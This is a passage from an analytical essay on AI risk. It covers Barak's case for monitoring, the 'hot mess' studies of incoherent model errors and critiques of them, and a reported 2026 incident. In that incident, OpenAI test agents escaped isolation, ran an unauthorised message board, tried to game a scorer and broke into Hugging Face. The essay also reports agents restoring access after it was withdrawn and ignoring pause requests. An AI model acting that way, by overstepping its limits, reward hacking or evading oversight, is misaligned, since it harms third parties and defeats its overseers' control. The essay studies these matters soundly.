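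Samuel didn't change his mind. In comments on an earlier paper by Wiener, he called Wiener's later fears "almost paranoid" and largely unjustified (Samuel, 1981). He approvingly quoted Wiener's 1952 remark that the danger of machines lay in "our own stupidities and shortcomings" rather than in any independent will. In a draft of the comments, he complained that people who agreed with Wiener blamed the computer for human failings.

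Samuel was probably right about the machines of his time, but his reply missed most of Wiener's warning. In one of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by filling warehouses with bottles nobody would buy. The factory has no will and does exactly what somebody programmed it to do. Samuel could fairly blame the owner, but that wouldn't prevent the bankruptcy. Wiener concluded that anyone who can't interfere with a machine once it has started should be quite sure they gave it the right purpose.

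The bottle factory does nothing to stop its owner from switching it off, so it isn't an adversarial hazard. Samuel's checkers program is one, at least for its human opponent, because it responds to whatever defence that person tries. His own program therefore shows that a machine can pursue a goal against opposition without having a will in his sense. Samuel knew its learning rules, but that didn't help him beat it.

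A homing torpedo is a simpler example. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, notes that cyberneticians saw no essential difference between a torpedo following its target and a person's intentional movements, since both rely on feedback. That claim is debatable, because people can also reflect on their aims and give them up, which torpedoes can't. Either way, if the ship turns, the torpedo turns too, so the danger changes in response to the defence.

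A captain may be able to fool the torpedo with a decoy that makes more noise than the ship. A more intelligent pursuer would learn to ignore decoys, or would wait in the harbour. Pursuing a goal is enough to make something an adversarial hazard, but its intelligence determines how many defences it can get round.

MIRI, a research institute that considers advanced AI lethally dangerous, argues that intelligence can in principle serve almost any goal that is simple enough to state. If so, a superintelligence could be dangerous without hating people, and it wouldn't automatically care about them. But the claim also allows for a superintelligence whose goals never conflict with anything people do to protect themselves, and such a system would not be an adversarial hazard, however intelligent it was.

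### Barak's views since 2025

Barak, who teaches at Harvard, now also works at OpenAI on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. His recent writing is more specific than his 2017 essay and gives little support to premise 4. In 2025, he wrote that AI systems used for important work should follow detailed specifications as reliably as the task requires, even when an adversary supplies some of their input. He added that nobody yet knew how to achieve this.

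He also thinks detection matters more than prevention, and quotes his former colleague Butler Lampson, who said that houses are safe from burglars because of alarms, not locks. An attacker who wants an AI system's help with a weapon can keep rephrasing a request until the system answers. If refusals fail 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is 99.4%. But if the project needs a hundred separate answers, a monitor that detects only 5% of such requests also has a 99.4% chance of detecting at least one.

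With detection, therefore, an attacker who keeps trying is more likely to be caught. The calculation holds only if the attacker can't learn which requests the monitor misses. An alarm also helps only if somebody can respond before the damage is done, so Wiener's point about speed applies to monitors too.

By March 2026, Barak had reported in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026) that models were becoming better aligned as they became more capable, but he didn't think the improvement was enough to match the higher stakes.

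In July, just before the attacks by OpenAI's agents came to light, Barak described the faults of current models as "bounded misalignment". A model may follow the letter of an instruction and ignore its spirit, or push so hard to complete a task that it breaks rules anyone would have expected it to keep. But in his view its failures are related to the task, and it doesn't generally pretend to work on one thing while secretly pursuing another.

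If misalignment is bounded, AI systems can check one another. If three monitors each miss 20% of failures and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss a failure only 0.8% of the time. But if the monitors share a hidden goal and cooperate, they may all deliberately ignore the same failure, and adding more monitors won't help. The value of this defence therefore depends almost entirely on whether Barak is right about how models fail.

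Barak doesn't claim certainty. His evidence includes an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, with reasoning so long that a summary of it took up 125 pages. He infers that models can already carry out long plans but sees no sign that they use this ability to scheme. Some reply that models may be scheming too well for anyone to notice. Barak admits that scheming is hard to test for and could emerge as models improve. He also thinks bounded misalignment could do extreme harm if people give such systems enough responsibility.

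Barak guesses that if advanced AI does turn out badly, there will be no single cause. He expects a "hot mess" in which many problems add up, which is closer to Perrow's accidents than to a conflict with a hostile machine. In a comment on the essay, he named two developments that could change his picture of AI systems as many separate employees who check one another's work. Models might begin to show the same long-term goals whatever job people gave them, including monitoring other models. Or companies might replace their many separate agents with a single system that talks to everyone and knows everything it has been told. He thinks that replacement would be a bad idea.

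## Whether capable AI systems fail at random or in one direction

The phrase "hot mess", which Barak used for his guess about how AI might go wrong, comes from a hypothesis by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), then a researcher at Google Brain. He proposed that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. He noticed that people who fear superintelligence usually expect it to pursue one goal relentlessly, as Bostrom's paper-clip machine does, but that humans, apparently the most intelligent animals on the planet, change their minds and sabotage their own plans.

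If he is right, a misaligned superintelligence would be more likely to cause something like an industrial accident than to take over the world on purpose. It would fail like a complicated machine, as the complication argument suggests, though its failures could still be very large.

Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea by surveying 14 acquaintances who had or were studying for a PhD. Four of them listed 60 machine-learning models, living things, famous people and organisations. Five people then ranked the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. (One person had two of these jobs.) He didn't tell them his hypothesis. Among living things, organisations and machine-learning models alike, entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

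He called this a pilot experiment. Its obvious weakness is that the raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, perhaps because he had described coherence in several ways. One description was how well a single fixed goal explains the entity's behaviour, and another was how far the entity avoids undermining itself. By the first description, a thermostat is extremely coherent and a person with a job, children and a garden is much less so, though the person isn't necessarily worse at getting things done.

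Sohl-Dickstein also recognized that people might judge clever animals incoherent because they can't follow what the animals are doing, as one would expect from Vingean uncertainty. A less coherent agent may still be more effective. Suppose one system has 10 units of ability and puts 80% of them towards its goal, while another has 100 units and puts only 30% towards its goal. The second system applies 30 units to its goal and the first applies 8. A reply on LessWrong, *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, argues that we should worry about how much influence a system has on its surroundings, whether or not it is coherent.

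### Bias and variance

Three years later, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the opinions with measurements. (Sohl-Dickstein, by then at Anthropic, was one of the colleagues.) They gave AI models the same task many times and split the errors into a part that always goes the same way, called bias, and a part that changes from run to run, called variance:

Error = Bias² + Variance.

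Suppose the right answer to a question is 10 and a system answers it four times. If it gives 14 every time, each answer is off by 4, so the mean squared error is 16. The average answer is also off by 4, so all of the error is bias. If the system gives 6, 14, 6 and 14, each answer is still off by 4 and the mean squared error is still 16. But the average answer is 10, so all of the error is variance.

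Error incoherence is the share of the error that is variance. It has nothing to do with whether superintelligence is an incoherent concept.

| Answers | Average answer | Mean squared error | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 14 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 6, 14, 6, 14 | 10 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| 10, 14, 10, 14 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |

The system in the last row has half the error of the system in the top row, but its errors are more incoherent. Incoherence describes the kind of error a system makes, not the amount.

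Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, generally running each task at least 30 times. The tasks included multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a harder science test. On these questions, they asked the leading models how probable each option was, so the models could give uncertain answers instead of picking one at random. They used an equivalent formula for probabilities, in which bias is the distance between the average forecast and the truth.

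They also used SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, and recorded which automatic checks each attempted solution passed. In another test, they asked models about topics such as self-preservation and whether they would accept changes to their goals. The models answered some of these questions in their own words, so there was no single right answer from which to measure bias. For those questions, the researchers converted each answer to a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how much the lists varied.

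### Longer reasoning, larger models, harder tasks

The clearest result was that models' errors were more incoherent on questions where they reasoned for longer. This held for every leading model and kind of task in the study. Harder questions usually take more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared different runs on the same question, splitting them into a longer half and a shorter half. Errors in the longer half were considerably more incoherent, although the two halves were about equally accurate. On SWE-bench, errors were also more incoherent in runs with more actions.

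Model size had a less consistent effect. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. On easy questions, their errors were also less incoherent. On the hardest questions, error incoherence stayed about the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks finished nearer that point. As the networks got larger, their bias shrank faster than their variance, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error. The researchers think the networks learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

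Averaging several answers made errors less incoherent. If the answers are independent, averaging n of them divides the variance by n and leaves the bias unchanged. For the system in the last row of the table, averaging four answers would reduce the variance from 4 to 1 and error incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. Experiments with groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini confirmed the effect. Averaging can't correct an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting somebody's files.

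Even though longer runs had more incoherent errors, allowing models a larger reasoning budget also helped slightly, except with Claude Sonnet 4. One possible explanation is that a larger budget gives a model more chances to notice a mistake and go back.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like a system steadily pursuing a goal it wasn't trained for. In their example, an AI system intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

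Hägele and colleagues make an exception for badly chosen training goals. Suppose developers want working programs but reward a model for passing automatic checks. If the model learns to fool the checks, it is *reward hacking*, or getting a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. A more capable model could be better at this, so bias might come to dominate its errors. The researchers believed that such mismatches played no significant part in their own tasks.

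### What random errors say about goals

The LessWrong user RobertM sharply criticised the paper in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, arguing that the researchers measure incoherence in a narrow technical sense but then use the word in its ordinary sense. A model with a bias of a millionth and a variance of a thousandth would count as highly incoherent because nearly all of its error is variance, even though it hardly makes any errors. A superintelligence that dominated people completely could therefore count as more incoherent than they are.

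One of the researchers replied in the discussion of *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the word "coherence" had caused much confusion, and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence. They revised their blog post. The researcher still thought a model with mostly random errors was the safer kind, because separate runs would be less likely to pursue the same unwanted goal.

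The SWE-bench formula shows how much depends on the definition. Suppose a model's programs pass a certain check with probability p. The error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the error incoherence is

p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p.

A programmer who accidentally makes a mistake in one program out of ten gets the same score, 0.9, as a saboteur who deliberately breaks one in ten, chosen at random. One commenter made a similar point about games, where the best strategy is often to be unpredictable. A guard who tosses a coin each night to decide which door to watch behaves unpredictably, though his goal stays the same.

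The same formula is also a reply to the complaint that the finding about length is trivial because people and machines make more mistakes on harder tasks. A lower pass rate on a single check lowers its error incoherence. For error incoherence to rise on longer tasks, a larger share of the failures must come from checks that the model sometimes passes rather than checks that it always fails.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* raises a better objection to that finding. A short chain of reasoning may support only one or two plausible answers to a question, while a long chain can make almost any answer look reasonable. Longer runs would then produce more varied answers because of the questions, regardless of the model. The comparison between runs on the same question doesn't rule this out.

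RobertM also complains that the paper rules out, by assumption, models that behave well while planning something else. The researcher answered that such a model would consistently bring about a result nobody wanted, which would appear as bias. That is true if the researchers could observe the result. But if the model recognised the tests and behaved well in them, the only errors left to measure would be its unintended mistakes, which could be as random as any other model's.

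Most of the test questions have little to do with goals, so random errors on them are weak evidence about whether a system pursues goals coherently. The researchers also compared separate runs and didn't study whether the errors within a single run fit together. By their measure, a system that chose a different harmful goal in each run and pursued it competently would have very incoherent errors.

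In the study's defence, a commenter argued that a system that is very good at pursuing the wrong goal should usually fail in the same way, because it would keep choosing whatever served that goal best. Varied failures are therefore some evidence against such a goal. This seems right, but the evidence is weak when the task gives the system no chance to pursue the goal.

The questions about self-preservation test this more directly. When Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it responded differently nearly every time. These answers are hard to reconcile with a settled wish to stay switched on, at least in what the model says. But they did this work in the summer of 2025, and companies have since released far more capable models.

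### Whether models have consistent preferences

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, seems to support the opposite conclusion. They tested whether a utility function could explain models' choices across many scenarios. A utility function gives every outcome a number, and a model that follows one always prefers the outcome with the higher number. They report that models' stated preferences become more coherent as capability increases, and take this as a sign that AI systems develop values of their own.

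Researchers can test whether a model's preferences are consistent by asking it to choose between A and B, between B and C, and between A and C. Two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and no utility function can produce them. A model that answered at random would therefore give circular answers a quarter of the time. If a model compares hundreds of outcomes and its answers are almost never circular, it isn't choosing at random.

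A model that chooses consistently may still not have preferences about the outcomes. If a model always picks the first option and researchers always list the options alphabetically, it will choose A over B, B over C and A over C, which is consistent. If the researchers reverse the order, the model's apparent preferences reverse too.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, looked for problems of this kind in surveys used to find out which culture's values a model shares. They tested whether the results reflect the model or the survey's design, whether a model that agrees with a culture on a few issues agrees with it on others, and whether prompts can reliably make a model represent a particular culture. They conclude that such surveys have significant limitations.

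Khan and colleagues studied cultural values, so their work doesn't refute *Utility Engineering*. But anyone who infers values from a model's answers needs to check that the answers stay consistent when the questions are asked differently, and that they predict something besides more answers.

The findings about preferences and errors can both be true, just as someone can always prefer tea to coffee and still spill drinks at random. Neither study observed what capable models do when given tools and several days to use them. An incident in July 2026 gives much more direct evidence about that.

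### The Hugging Face incident

That month, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task requires an agent to exploit a weakness in software to retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without the internet, but many of them got online, exchanged messages and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that it had no plans to release.

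OpenAI also allowed outsiders to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read closely, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions.

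Many of the agents had impossible tasks, which ExploitGym included unintentionally. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 were 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Within hours, the agents found a way to work out the flag for any task. They then read about ExploitGym online and concluded that the scorer would reject any flag not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI's version had no such check, but the agents spent days trying to get around one. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on their search for solutions online. The attack didn't improve their scores.

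### A failure of isolation

These events can be read as a normal accident in a complicated system. The agents shared software with faults nobody knew about. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning and raise an alarm, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. One team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who led the response to a related fault in early July didn't realise what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also stresses that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

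This account explains why the breach happened during internal tests, where OpenAI had switched off or left out many of its usual safeguards. When OpenAI later repeated the tests with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. The account also suggests repairs, such as better isolation and monitoring, which OpenAI has begun to make.

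In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the shared software and withdrew the access that agents had gained, which incidentally erased an earlier message board. But within days, agents had created another one by a different method and were online again. In that respect, at least, they were an adversarial hazard rather than a random one.

The systems didn't need ill will to do this. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was exploring what it could do, and was fairly cautious.

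### Many agents, one aim

The incident can also be read as a large group working towards a single end. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents with impossible tasks all sought a general method of tricking the scorer. One agent took charge of much of the work and sent out hundreds of assignments, which other agents often divided up and passed on. Of 30 runs the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that began with this agent. Some agents took part in experiments that might ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others.

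Unlike a list of software faults, this explains the persistence and the division of labour. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea of an AI system that abandons its task to read French poetry. These agents used a very large amount of reasoning, and some chose riskier methods as they went on, but they kept working on the problem of the scorer.

The agents were far from united, though. OpenAI describes agents that got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. Some identified the attack as wrong and refused to join, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that started work on ExploitGym never used the main message board.

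A shared aim also doesn't prove that the model had a lasting goal of its own. OpenAI had given every agent the same kind of job, so they all had the same reason to fool the scorer. But some went further and sought access or information because it might be useful to the group. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also broke deeper into OpenAI's systems, but Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate that.

The incident fits the exception that Hägele and colleagues made for badly chosen training goals. They had advised researchers to worry relatively more about reward hacking. OpenAI found that attempts at this sort of cheating became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model, and that the training then reinforced them. If OpenAI is right, the agents failed in one direction because their training pushed them that way.

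Their measure fits the incident less well because it compares runs that can't affect one another. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has one chance in a thousand of discovering a way to cheat, so that there is a 70% chance at least one will. If the agents can't communicate, about one of them will cheat and its behaviour will look like a random fault, but if they share a message board, all 1,200 can use the discovery.

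One agent can make another willing to take an action, as well as show it how. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent stopped because it thought running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission and continued. Averaging over many agents won't cancel out errors like this one, because they are no longer independent.
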